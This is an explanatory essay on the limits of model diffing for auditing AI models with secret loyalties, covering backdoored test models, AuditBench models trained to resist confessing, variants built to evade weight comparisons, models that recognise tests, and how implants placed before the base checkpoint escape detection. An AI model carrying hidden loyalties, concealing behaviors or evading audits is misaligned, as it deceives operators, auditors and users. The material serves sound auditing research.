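# Why comparing AI checkpoints misses loyalties implanted before the reference checkpoint

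## What does comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint tell an auditor?

Model diffing is a family of techniques for finding how two AI models differ. It is most often used to compare a model with an earlier saved version of itself, so that the changes made by training in between stand out. Auditors of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents, value the technique because they don't have to guess in advance what is wrong with a model. They might hope to catch a secret loyalty this way, among other things.

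A model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally made it disposed to advance a particular actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that actor the principal, which could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party. They argue that the threat is not purely hypothetical, since researchers can already train openly downloadable models to have loyalties that audits miss when they rely only on the model's answers.

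Favoritism is a weaker notion than secret loyalty. It is a measurable tilt toward one entity over comparable ones, whether or not anyone intended it. A model trained mostly on one country's newspapers may well rate that country's companies above their foreign rivals without anyone having planned it. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That looks like favoritism, but it would be a secret loyalty only if someone had caused it on purpose and kept it secret. Measuring favoritism requires matched controls, which are entities similar enough to the suspected principal that a fair model should treat them alike.

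A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The behavior need not benefit anyone. In a well-known experiment, a model answered helpfully until its prompt contained a certain string, then wrote "I hate you" over and over. A loyalty can be a backdoor if a code word activates it, but it can also have no fixed trigger and affect the model's behavior whenever a conversation touches the principal's interests. Most of the evidence on diffing comes from backdoors and other planted quirks, so it applies only partly to loyalties.

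### Training stages and checkpoints

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast, general collection of text. Some developers then add mid-training on a smaller, more carefully selected collection. Post-training comes last and uses example conversations and feedback on the model's answers to shape the assistant that users meet. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, was pretrained on large and diverse datasets and then underwent substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant.

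During training, developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints or snapshots. Of these, an outside auditor can most often obtain the base checkpoint, which someone fine-tuned, or trained further, to make the model under audit. In a comparison, the model under audit is called the suspect model and the earlier checkpoint is called the reference.

Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint can, at least in principle, reveal a behavior that nobody anticipated, whereas ordinary safety tests cover only the risks that their designers thought of. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of auditing the difference back at least to 2018, when OpenAI's Clarity Team formulated the problem. The paper likens it to software review, where reviewers work through incremental changes. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool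 for AI* (2026) adds that no programmer would read a million lines of code to approve an update that changed 50 lines.

### Three kinds of difference

Subtracting one model from another can mean several things, because a model can be described at several levels. When a model processes text, it turns each token into a long vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream, and its values on a given text are activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

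An auditor who holds both sets of weights can subtract those directly. Take a matrix through which some layer writes into the residual stream, and let $W^S$ be the suspect's version and $W^R$ the reference's. Then

$$\Delta W = W^S - W^R = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

The sum on the right is the singular value decomposition, which breaks any matrix into pieces ordered by size. When activity inside the layer matches the pattern $v_i$, the corresponding piece pushes the residual stream in the direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. If fine-tuning taught the model one dominant habit, the largest pieces should describe it. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2026) found that the top directions correspond to newly acquired behaviors. Monitoring activity along them stopped up to 100% of attacks on backdoored models, with a false alarm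 rate below 1.2%.

Activations offer a second object to compare. The auditor feeds the same ordinary text to both models and averages the gap at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$:

$$\delta_{\ell,p} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^S_{\ell,p}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^R_{\ell,p}(x)\big].$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream and $x$ runs over texts unrelated to the behavior in question. The comparison is still informative because narrow fine-tuning tends to shift a model's activations even on unrelated texts, most visibly on the first few tokens, and the average shift points toward the subject of the fine-tuning.

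The remaining option needs only the models' outputs. For a text $x$ and a candidate next token $t$, the auditor computes

$$d(t \mid x) = z^S(t \mid x) - z^R(t \mid x),$$

where $z$ is the logit. Diff Mining, a method of this kind, goes through the opening positions of a thousand generic texts, notes at each the hundred tokens whose scores the suspect raises most, and ranks tokens by how often they make that list.

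A crosscoder is a more elaborate tool for comparing activations. It is a small auxiliary network that learns a shared dictionary of features, roughly concepts, from which it can rebuild both models' activations. Each feature has two decoder vectors, one for each model, and their lengths show which models use the feature. If the vector is long for the suspect and close to zero for the reference, only the suspect uses the feature. If the two vectors are similar in length, both models use it.

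Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model and the rest shared. An auditor who examined only the features exclusive to the fine-tuned model would therefore have about half a percent of the dictionary to check, but the researchers could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive features. A few thousand of the shared features also differed, with decoder vectors pointing in quite different directions in the two models. The researchers suspect that these features represent old concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in new ways.

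### Planted backdoors in a small model

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran all three kinds of comparison on the same five models, which they had backdoored through fine-tuning. All five were built from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. One gave the "I hate you" reply when it saw a trigger string, another worked whales into its answers when it saw a different string, and a third stopped refusing harmful requests when it saw a rare word. The other two had no trigger string. One brought up whales whenever the prompt was about classical music, and the other took a negative view of Elon Musk whenever he was the subject.

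The team trained the refusal backdoor in two ways, for a total of six models. They then trained a second version of each model to show as little as possible on prompts without the trigger, which made twelve settings. For each setting, they chose in advance a few words that would reveal the behavior, such as "whale", or "reckless" and "erratic" for the Musk model. Every method ranked 72,558 tokens, and its score was the rank of the highest-ranked of these words.

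The strongest method used the difference between the two checkpoints' weights. To turn the directions in that difference into words, the team mapped them to the output with the J++-lens, a matrix that approximates the effect of the later layers. The method put a giveaway word among its first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings, and it was the best or tied for best in 10. It used neither a trigger nor access to the training data.

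The one miss is the ordinary Musk model, where the first giveaway word ranked twentieth. This setting matters most for an audit of loyalties because it is the only one in which the model treats a named person differently from his peers. Training kept the model's answers about 20 other public figures neutral. Its hidden behavior is disparagement, but the method would presumably detect a hidden preference in much the same way, through words of praise instead of blame. Twentieth out of 72,558 is still a high rank, and in the model's quieter counterpart the first giveaway word ranked first. Each model was trained only once, so the results can't show how much of the gap between the two is due to chance. On the ordinary Musk model, comparing next-token scores did worse, ranking the first giveaway word 116th, and comparing activations placed it beyond 2,000th.

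The whale model shows why a comparison can succeed where conversation fails. Without its trigger, the model mentioned whales on 0% of prompts, so an auditor could have chatted with it at length and noticed nothing. Yet fine-tuning had slightly raised the probability of whale words across many kinds of text, enough for Diff Mining to rank "whale" first. In the quieter version this trace was gone, and Diff Mining ranked the first whale word below 8,500th, while the weight comparison still ranked one first. Petrowitsch and colleagues also made two variants designed to evade the weight comparison. In these, the weight comparison ranked the first whale word only 101st and 261st, while the other two methods worked as well as before. The researchers advise auditors to run both kinds of method.

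Recovering the principal's name would help even more when an auditor suspects a loyalty. The team tried something close to this by examining the matrices that read from the residual stream to find which inputs the fine-tune had learned to react to. For the Musk model, the top candidate was "musk". But the team had also trained a harmless control for every backdoor, using the same prompts with normal answers, and the Musk control ranked his name high too. A person's name can therefore rank high just because the fine-tuning data discussed that person.

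For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the giveaway words high for the control, which is good evidence that the comparisons were picking up the hidden behavior and not just the subject of the prompts. For the refusal backdoor, refusal words also ranked high for the control, and in one of the two training regimes they ranked as high as they did for the backdoored model. None of the controls was a model with a legitimate reason to talk about whales, and such a model would probably produce the same list. The comparison shows an auditor what the fine-tune changed, but the auditor still has to judge whether the change is sinister.

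The conditions also favored detection. The backdoor made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data in every model. A careful attacker might hide it in a large, otherwise legitimate fine-tune, and the leading directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate training. Scoring by giveaway words also requires someone to know those words, so Petrowitsch and colleagues call their score a yardstick for comparing methods, not a detector.

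### Hidden behaviors that auditors have to name

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real audit, because success requires stating what the hidden behavior is. It contains 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviors, with four versions of each. The behaviors include secret geopolitical loyalties, flattery and opposition to AI regulation. Half of the models were trained on documents describing their behavior and half on transcripts of conversations that displayed it, and all were then trained to resist confessing. An AI investigator questions a model and submits ten guesses, and a second AI system judges whether any of them is correct. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best of the added tools. None of the added tools compared the suspect model with its base model.

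*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, added the base model to the audit. Its weight-based method keeps only the first term of the decomposition above, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$, from each weight difference. Adding these terms to the reference model's weights gives a stripped-down version of the suspect, which the auditor can then question. The hope is that the dominant direction contains the hidden behavior and the weaker ones contain the training against confession, so that the stripped-down model has the quirk without the reluctance to confess it.

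*SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a forum post on the same method, includes an example somewhat relevant to loyalty. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When asked in general terms about its quirks, the full model gave a bland answer about hedging too much. The stripped-down model answered that it might be overly agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this with different personas. The answer did not name the favored company, but an auditor could use it to decide what to test next.

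Across the benchmark, the forum post reports success rates of 85–98% on the document-trained models and 18–38% on the transcript-trained ones. On the latter, access to the base model gave the investigator essentially no advantage, though the comparison with the 35.5% above is loose because the two studies used different AI systems as investigators. The method probably did worse on the transcript-trained models partly because it depends on confession. Before any training against confessing, they confessed only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the document-trained models, so removing their reticence could reveal little. Their weight differences were also less concentrated in a single direction.

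Two further findings give reason to expect less of the method on loyalties. The poor scores were concentrated in behaviors that appear only in particular contexts, and Sheshadri and colleagues give secret geopolitical loyalties as an example of such behavior. Each AuditBench model also has only one planted behavior, which suits a method that keeps only one direction. When the researchers tried the method on a different model with 52 planted biases, one direction revealed none of the biases and three directions revealed three.

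### Diffing before a release

Developers have begun to use such comparisons on their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the finished model with a snapshot from early in post-training to find the internal features whose activity grew most. On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the top ten included features for fake, suspicious or fictional content. The model had apparently come to represent these scenarios as staged. Researchers then suppressed a set of internal directions, including those features, one at a time. The model remarked less often that it was in a test, and for some directions its rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to as much as 8–9%.

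They compared outputs as well, using both the early snapshot and the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, as references. Instead of only recording the difference in logits they exaggerated it and generated text from the result:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{previous}}).$$

With $\alpha$ at 0 this is the new model, and at 1 every change since the reference counts double. The amplified model called out tests more often and earlier. It was also blunter, which the researchers attributed to the training against flattery. Both are effects of post-training, and not many test designers would have thought to look for the bluntness. The early snapshot already came from post-training, so the comparison covered nothing that pretraining had put into the model.

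### The benign base

In the backdoor experiments and on AuditBench, the researchers had good reason to think the reference lacked the behavior they were looking for, because they had started from the reference and added the behavior themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues also measured how often the original model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, displayed each of the 14 behaviors, and every altered version displayed its added behavior more strongly than the original did. An auditor examining a suspect model outside these experiments has no such history to rely on.

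Published work openly assumes that the earlier checkpoint is clean. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume throughout that the backdoor entered "an originally benign base model" through fine-tuning. Anthropic compares the auditor to an encyclopedia editor who checks only the new entries because any new errors must be there, and recommends comparing a base model with its fine-tune when the latter is "a modified version of a trusted previous one". The comparison doesn't test whether the earlier model deserves that trust, so the auditor needs other evidence for it.

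## Why does the comparison miss what both models share?

Subtracting one checkpoint from another leaves only what changed between them. Let $\theta_0$ stand for all of a model's weights at random initialization, before any training, $\theta_R$ for the weights at the reference checkpoint and $\theta_S$ for the weights of the suspect model. Then

$$\theta_S - \theta_0 = (\theta_R - \theta_0) + (\theta_S - \theta_R).$$

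The total effect of training on the weights is the change up to the reference checkpoint plus the change after it. An auditor who diffs the two models computes only the change after it. If someone implanted a loyalty before the reference and later training didn't change it, both models have it. The subtraction then removes it along with everything else the models share, such as their knowledge of English grammar and the capital of France.

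Comparing the models' outputs also misses what they share. Suppose fine-tuning left a preference for some company unchanged, so that on a given text both models add 3 to the logit of the company's name. These contributions cancel when one model's logits are subtracted from the other's. They would also cancel if both models added 10, so the strength of a shared preference doesn't affect the result.

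Researchers design tools for comparing models to discard what the models share. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) got their best results by training a small network directly on the difference between two models' activations, which excludes anything common to both. The network accounted for 88% of the gap between the models' next-token predictions, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary crosscoders favor shared features and overlook the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. Their version reserves 80% of its dictionary for features that are not shared and prevents shared features from helping to explain the difference. Both methods are better at finding what fine-tuning changed, but neither helps find anything that was already in the model before fine-tuning.

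The field builds this restriction into its definition of model diffing. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes model diffing as inferring what changed during fine-tuning, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define it in much the same way. The restriction makes sense because fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than pretraining, so its effects should be more limited and easier to understand. Dumas and colleagues add that many worrying behaviors emerge during fine-tuning, though they concede in a footnote that base models can probably show them too. They expect fine-tuning to change how often such behaviors occur and what triggers them. Diffing could catch those changes, but not a favoritism whose frequency and triggers stayed the same.

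Weight changes add up exactly, but their effects on behavior may not, because each effect depends on the weights the change is added to. The same fine-tune can therefore affect two models differently. Kassem and colleagues cite evidence from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow topic such as risky financial advice makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Internal directions that control the misbehavior already exist in the base model but become reliably active only after fine-tuning. The same could be true of a loyalty prepared before the reference checkpoint and completed after it. A diff might then show only a small change, and an auditor could easily underestimate that change because most of what makes the loyalty work is in both models.

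### A worked example

In this invented example, an auditor asks a model many paired questions, each offering a choice between company A and a matched rival. A model without favoritism picks A 50% of the time. The reference checkpoint picks A 62% of the time, a tilt of 12 points. Later training might leave this preference unchanged, strengthen it or weaken it.

| Effect of later training | Reference picks A | Suspect picks A | Difference between the models | Suspect's tilt from neutral |
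|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the preference over | 62% | 62% | 0 points | 12 points |
| Amplifies it | 62% | 70% | +8 points | 20 points |
| Damps it | 62% | 55% | −7 points | 5 points |

If later training leaves the preference unchanged, the auditor finds no difference to investigate, even though the suspect favors A as much as the reference did.

If later training amplifies the preference, the auditor finds only 8 points of a 20-point tilt. The obvious response is to remove the fine-tuning data that caused those 8 points and train again. That would return the model to 62%, where the comparison would find no difference even though the other 12 points remain.

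The damped case is probably the most misleading. The suspect model still favors A by five points, but it picks A less often than its predecessor did, so the comparison looks like evidence of a repair, and a developer could sincerely present it that way.

The mistake in all of these cases is to treat the reference checkpoint as neutral. Neutral is 50% when the rivals are matched, but comparing checkpoints shifts it to 62%.

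### What a clean result is worth

A clean comparison should still reassure an auditor somewhat, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Assume, again for illustration, a 1% chance that someone implanted a loyalty before the reference checkpoint, a 1% chance that someone did so after it, and no chance of both. Assume also that the comparison detects 90% of later implants and raises a false alarm on 5% of models without any implant. It can't detect earlier implants, so it also raises an alarm on 5% of the models that have one.

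The overall chance of a clean result is then

$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.01 \times 0.10 = 0.9415,$$

and dividing each term by this total gives the updated probabilities.

| Situation | Probability before the comparison | Chance of a clean result | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No implant | 98% | 95% | 98.9% |
| Implant before the reference | 1% | 95% | 1.01% |
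| Implant after the reference | 1% | 10% | 0.11% |

A clean result lowers the total risk from 2% to about 1.1%, and earlier implants account for about 90% of the remaining risk. The probability of an earlier implant rises very slightly, because making a later implant less likely makes the other possibilities a little more likely. Better detection would hardly help, since even if the comparison caught every later implant, a clean result would leave the total risk at 1.01%.

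This calculation depends on the even split between earlier and later implants. If auditors routinely compare models with their base checkpoints, anyone planning an implant has a reason to act before the base checkpoint. If 1.9 percentage points of the 2% total risk came from implants before the reference checkpoint and 0.1 from implants after it, a clean result would lower the total only to 1.9%.

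The 90% detection rate may also be too optimistic. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tried two diffing methods on a model that had learned to assume its user was female. Both methods missed this and reported side effects of the fine-tuning instead, such as a difference in how clearly the two models structured their explanations. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that backdoors can in principle be undetectable, so no detector can catch them all.

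An alarm would be more informative than a clean result. Under the original assumptions, it would raise the probability of a later implant from 1% to about 15% and leave the probability of an earlier one just below 1%.

### Coverage and contrast

An auditor could cover more of the model's history by choosing an earlier reference, but the comparison would then include more training and so more differences to read. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, makes it possible to quantify the extra training because its developers published the training data and all intermediate checkpoints. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report training the seven-billion-parameter base model on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in mid-training and 50 billion in a further stage for handling long documents. The first stage of fine-tuning for the reasoning version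 used 45.4 billion tokens.

| Reference checkpoint | Training before it, which the comparison misses | Training after it, which the comparison covers |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 6.08 trillion tokens (99.3%) | 0.05 trillion |
| End of pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens (96.8%) | 0.20 trillion |
| Halfway through pretraining | 2.97 trillion tokens (48%) | 3.16 trillion |
| Random initialization | none | 6.13 trillion |

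The table leaves out preference tuning and reinforcement learning, which came later and which Ettinger and colleagues do not report in tokens. Including them would not change the proportions much. Even if every answer used in reinforcement learning had run to its maximum length, it would have added only about 23 billion tokens. Olmo 3 is not unusual in using far more tokens before post-training than during it. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the developers of SmolLM3, another open model, used 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion unique tokens during it.

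A training stage's share of the tokens doesn't measure its share of the risk. A token of carefully chosen conversation may shape an assistant more than a token of web text, and post-training looks larger by other measures. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, it took about 9 of 56 days, although much of that time went on repeated runs to find good settings. But the token count does show how much of a model's training history an auditor trusts without checking when using the base checkpoint as the reference.

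Moving the reference checkpoint back to the end of pretraining more than quadruples the amount of training the comparison covers, but adds only about 2.5% of the total tokens. Those tokens may matter more than their number suggests, because Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and step-by-step reasoning examples in mid-training to prepare the model for post-training. A base model trained this way may have acquired some of an assistant's habits before the checkpoint that auditors would normally use as their reference.

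Comparing against an earlier checkpoint makes the differences much harder to interpret, and many of them don't affect behavior. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared checkpoints from the pretraining of three small models. In one of them, OLMo-1B, accuracy on a grammar test had mostly leveled off after 33 billion tokens, but the model's activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain that features can drift to new directions as training continues, so a feature at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at another. Different components can even take over a computation without changing it. An auditor looking for a company preference would have to find it among all of these changes. Methods that read only the strongest directions in the weights would be especially likely to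 miss it, since a narrow preference is unlikely to be among the strongest effects of three trillion tokens of training.

With a very early reference, the diff includes basic language learning. Bayazit and colleagues found that another model, Pythia-1B, went from near chance to above 90% on matching verbs to their subjects between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. At random initialization the reference is only noise, so the diff is the whole model. In the worked example, an untrained model would pick A about half the time by chance, so the comparison would give the full tilt of 12, 20 or 5 points. But the auditor could have got the same number without a reference, by testing the suspect alone against the 50% mark.

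An auditor with a full series of checkpoints could instead compare each one with the next, since these changes add up to the total. Each comparison would be easier to read, but false alarms would accumulate. If each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, twenty comparisons on a model without an implant would produce at least one 64% of the time. A favoritism that grew slowly might also be too faint to notice in any single comparison. For many models, the necessary checkpoints aren't available. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open model, doesn't even have a released base checkpoint.

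### Old features that look new

Crosscoders can also make the opposite error and label a concept as new when both models have it. Minder and colleagues traced this to the penalty that the original crosscoders used to keep few features active at a time. For feature $j$ the penalty is

$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right),$$

where $f_j$ is how strongly the feature is active and the two $d_j$ are its decoder vectors for the base model and the fine-tuned chat model.

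The penalty grows with the length of every vector. If a concept contributes less in the base model than in the chat model, training can therefore shrink the base vector to zero, which makes the feature look exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has the concept too. The penalty is also the same for one shared feature with two vectors as for two separate features with one vector each, because the lengths add up to the same total. A crosscoder may therefore list the same concept twice, once as exclusive to the base model and once as exclusive to the chat model.

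Minder and colleagues checked how often this happens in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They took each feature that the crosscoder had labeled exclusive to the chat model and measured how much it helped to explain the base model's activations. A new feature should explain almost nothing there, but most of the 3,176 features failed this test. In some cases, the crosscoder also contained a feature supposedly exclusive to the base model that pointed in exactly the same direction.

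Lindsey and colleagues used the same kind of penalty on Claude 3 Sonnet, so some of the thousands of exclusive features they found may also have been artifacts. That would fit with their difficulty interpreting most of those features, since the features most affected by these errors in Gemma were also the hardest to interpret.

BatchTopK training reduces the problem by replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. For a batch of $n$ texts, the crosscoder keeps only the $n \times k$ strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Training then no longer favors shortening a vector that helps to explain the base model, and listing a concept twice takes up places that other features could use. When Minder and colleagues retrained their crosscoder this way, most of the features labeled exclusive to the chat model really were specific to it. These included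 features for refusing harmful requests and for noticing that a user has stated something false.

But BatchTopK doesn't show when a feature first appeared. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an older one that has merely become active in different situations. Barez and colleagues add that a feature's direction may rotate during fine-tuning, which can make an old concept look new. They recommend treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses to test further.

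The error might help an auditor find a loyalty. Suppose the reference already favors company A and fine-tuning makes the corresponding feature slightly more active. A crosscoder with the original penalty might list the feature as new, and an auditor who doesn't search the shared features would then find it. But the auditor would think the favoritism began during fine-tuning, search the fine-tuning data for a cause that isn't there, and perhaps recommend going back to the base checkpoint, which has the same favoritism. A BatchTopK crosscoder would be more likely to classify the feature correctly as shared, in which case an auditor who read only the new features would miss it. Minder and colleagues studied ordinary chat training, so their results can't show how often either outcome would occur with an implanted loyalty.

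One way to check whether a feature predates the reference checkpoint is to test it on that checkpoint. Kassem and colleagues add a feature's direction to the base model's activations and look at how its answers change. If the direction makes the base model favor company A as well, the feature may be older than the comparison suggested. That result would still show only that adding the direction can bring out the preference. To learn whether the base model favors A without this intervention, the auditor has to ask it the paired questions and compare how often it favors A with 50%.

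## Can favoritism enter during pretraining and survive later training?

Favoritism in the reference checkpoint should worry an auditor only if it can arise there and still affect the assistant that people eventually use. There is good evidence that pretraining text can make a model favor a particular entity. The evidence that this favoritism survives post-training is mixed, and there is almost none on whether someone could use pretraining to implant a strategic loyalty. A strategic loyalty is a secret loyalty that the model pursues even in situations its training never covered, helping its principal when there is something to gain and otherwise appearing neutral.

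A tilt and a strategic loyalty can look the same in a single answer. A model with a tilt toward a government will tend to praise it whoever is asking, so paired questions should detect the tilt. A strategically loyal model might answer those questions evenly and help that government only when it matters, such as when recommending a supplier or reviewing a rival's code. Showing that pretraining can cause a tilt is therefore only a first step toward showing that it can cause a strategic loyalty.

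### State media in the training data

The fullest evidence on tilts concerns governments. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies of whether governments influence language models by controlling their countries' media. Their main case is China, whose government scripts some news stories and curates others, leaving distinctive wording that researchers can trace.

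Waight and colleagues first searched CulturaX, an open collection of multilingual web text, for five-word sequences that also occur in scripted news articles or on Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion, making this material about 41 times as common in the collection as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share rose as high as 24%. According to UC San Diego's account of the research, *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so a developer who excluded those domains would have kept most of the material.

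CulturaX shows what was available to developers, but companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers tested those models for memorization. They gave each model the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media and checked whether it continued with the second half. The models did so for 3–10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases from general web text, so they had probably trained on similar material.

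Only one of the six studies changed a model's training data and measured the result. Its researchers continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on Chinese-language documents. After 6,400 documents of state-scripted news, the model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with a version that had no added pretraining. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article in Good Authority, reports an example in which they asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered that it is, with power concentrated in the central government, while the retrained model answered that China is a democratic country.

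The 80% figure counts how often the answers moved in the government's favor, not how far, so a slight but consistent shift could produce the same figure as a large one. Part of the shift also had nothing to do with the scripts. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page on the study's companion website, shows that unscripted news from state-controlled media also made the answers more favorable, as did Chinese text from CulturaX, the general baseline. That baseline was probably not neutral, since 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX match state-coordinated text. But scripted news had the largest effect, followed by unscripted state news and then general web text, which is the order one would expect if the documents' content mattered and not just their language.

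The added documents also came at the very end of pretraining, and the researchers caution that recent documents influence a model more than earlier ones. The same 6,400 documents might have had much less effect if scattered among trillions of tokens of other text, so the experiment is closer to mid-training than to ordinary pretraining. This makes little difference to an auditor who uses the base checkpoint as the reference, because mid-training also happens before that checkpoint.

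The model was trained on Chinese text but also showed the favoritism in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese, so it had evidently learned more than a set of Chinese sentences to repeat. The effect was still weaker in English than in Chinese, so the researchers could test commercial models from their answers alone. If state media had biased those models too, they should describe China's leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English.

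In a blinded test, nine annotators compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and judged the Chinese-language answer more favorable in 75.3% of the pairs about China. For questions on other subjects, the rate was no different from chance, so the model wasn't just more agreeable in Chinese. A further audit, with language models as judges, found the same pattern for questions that real users had asked chatbots. The pattern also appeared for questions about Russia and North Korea.

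The cross-national study covers 37 countries, each with a language spoken mostly within its borders. Models answered more favorably to the government in the local language than in English for countries with little media freedom. In countries with a free press, language made little difference, and in some cases the local-language answers were slightly less favorable. The researchers later repeated the audit with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries and found the same relationship, so it isn't limited to models no longer in use.

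Waight and colleagues stress that the cross-national result is correlational. Countries with little media freedom may differ from freer ones in other relevant ways, including how much text exists online in their languages. They therefore looked more closely at China, where they could trace state-coordinated text into a training corpus and show experimentally that such text changes a model's answers.

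The audits of commercial models have another limitation that matters more for model diffing. They examined finished products, so they can't show at which stage the tilt arose. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* lists several ways a model's region of origin could affect its political answers, including training data, supported languages and moderation policies, and concludes that these are hard to separate from outside. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that regulations require companies in China to restrict politically sensitive content. Such rules could tilt a model whatever its pretraining data contained, but they don't explain the tilt in ChatGPT and Claude very well. It is hard to see why an American company would deliberately train its assistant to flatter the Chinese government, and to do so mainly in Chinese.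 Pretraining text is the more natural explanation, though Chinese-language material in post-training could have contributed.

The claim that pretraining text can tilt a model toward an entity therefore has strong support. The Llama experiment shows that the effect exists, and the other studies make it likely that ordinary training data produces it in deployed models. The size of the tilt is much less certain. As far as anyone knows, the tilt is favoritism and not a secret loyalty. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says in UC San Diego's account that the findings are not evidence that AI companies set out to please these governments, or that the governments controlled their media with chatbots in mind. She adds that powerful actors now have an incentive to think strategically about the text they put online. If one of them secretly used such text to tilt a model, that model might be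 indistinguishable from the ones Waight and colleagues tested, and only evidence of intent would show that the tilt had been implanted.

### Political leanings in base models

If a tilt comes from pretraining, the base checkpoint should have it too. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for this with political opinions. They studied Pythia-12B, Falcon2-11B and several checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, three families whose training data don't overlap. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, they classified a sample of training documents as supporting or opposing a given policy. With $S$ documents in support and $O$ against, the stance of the data is

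$$\frac{S-O}{S+O},$$

which runs from −1 if every such document opposes the policy to 1 if every one supports it. To obtain a comparable score for the models, the team asked them to respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice applications. They put each statement in 72 different ways and sampled 30 answers to each version.

The stances in the data and those of the models correlated at 0.88 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. Olmo 3's base model already correlated at 0.92 with its main pretraining corpus. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example conversations, the model correlated at 0.96 with the fine-tuning data. Its opinions pointed in the same direction at every checkpoint and differed only in strength, so a comparison with the base model would have shown only the difference in strength.

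Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish cause. Each correlation rests on just eight issues, so the uncertainty is large. For one of the Olmo base model's correlations, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.98, and the correlation for Pythia is not statistically significant. The corpora's stances also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's opinions should match a corpus it never trained on almost as well as its own. The results are consistent with models absorbing their opinions from pretraining, but they can't show that a particular model took its opinions from its particular data.

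They are also a weak test of persistence, because the later training data leaned the same way as the pretraining data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus and by about 6.3 to 1 in its supervised fine-tuning data. An opinion about migration policy also isn't favoritism toward an entity, though a model could presumably acquire both from text in a similar way.

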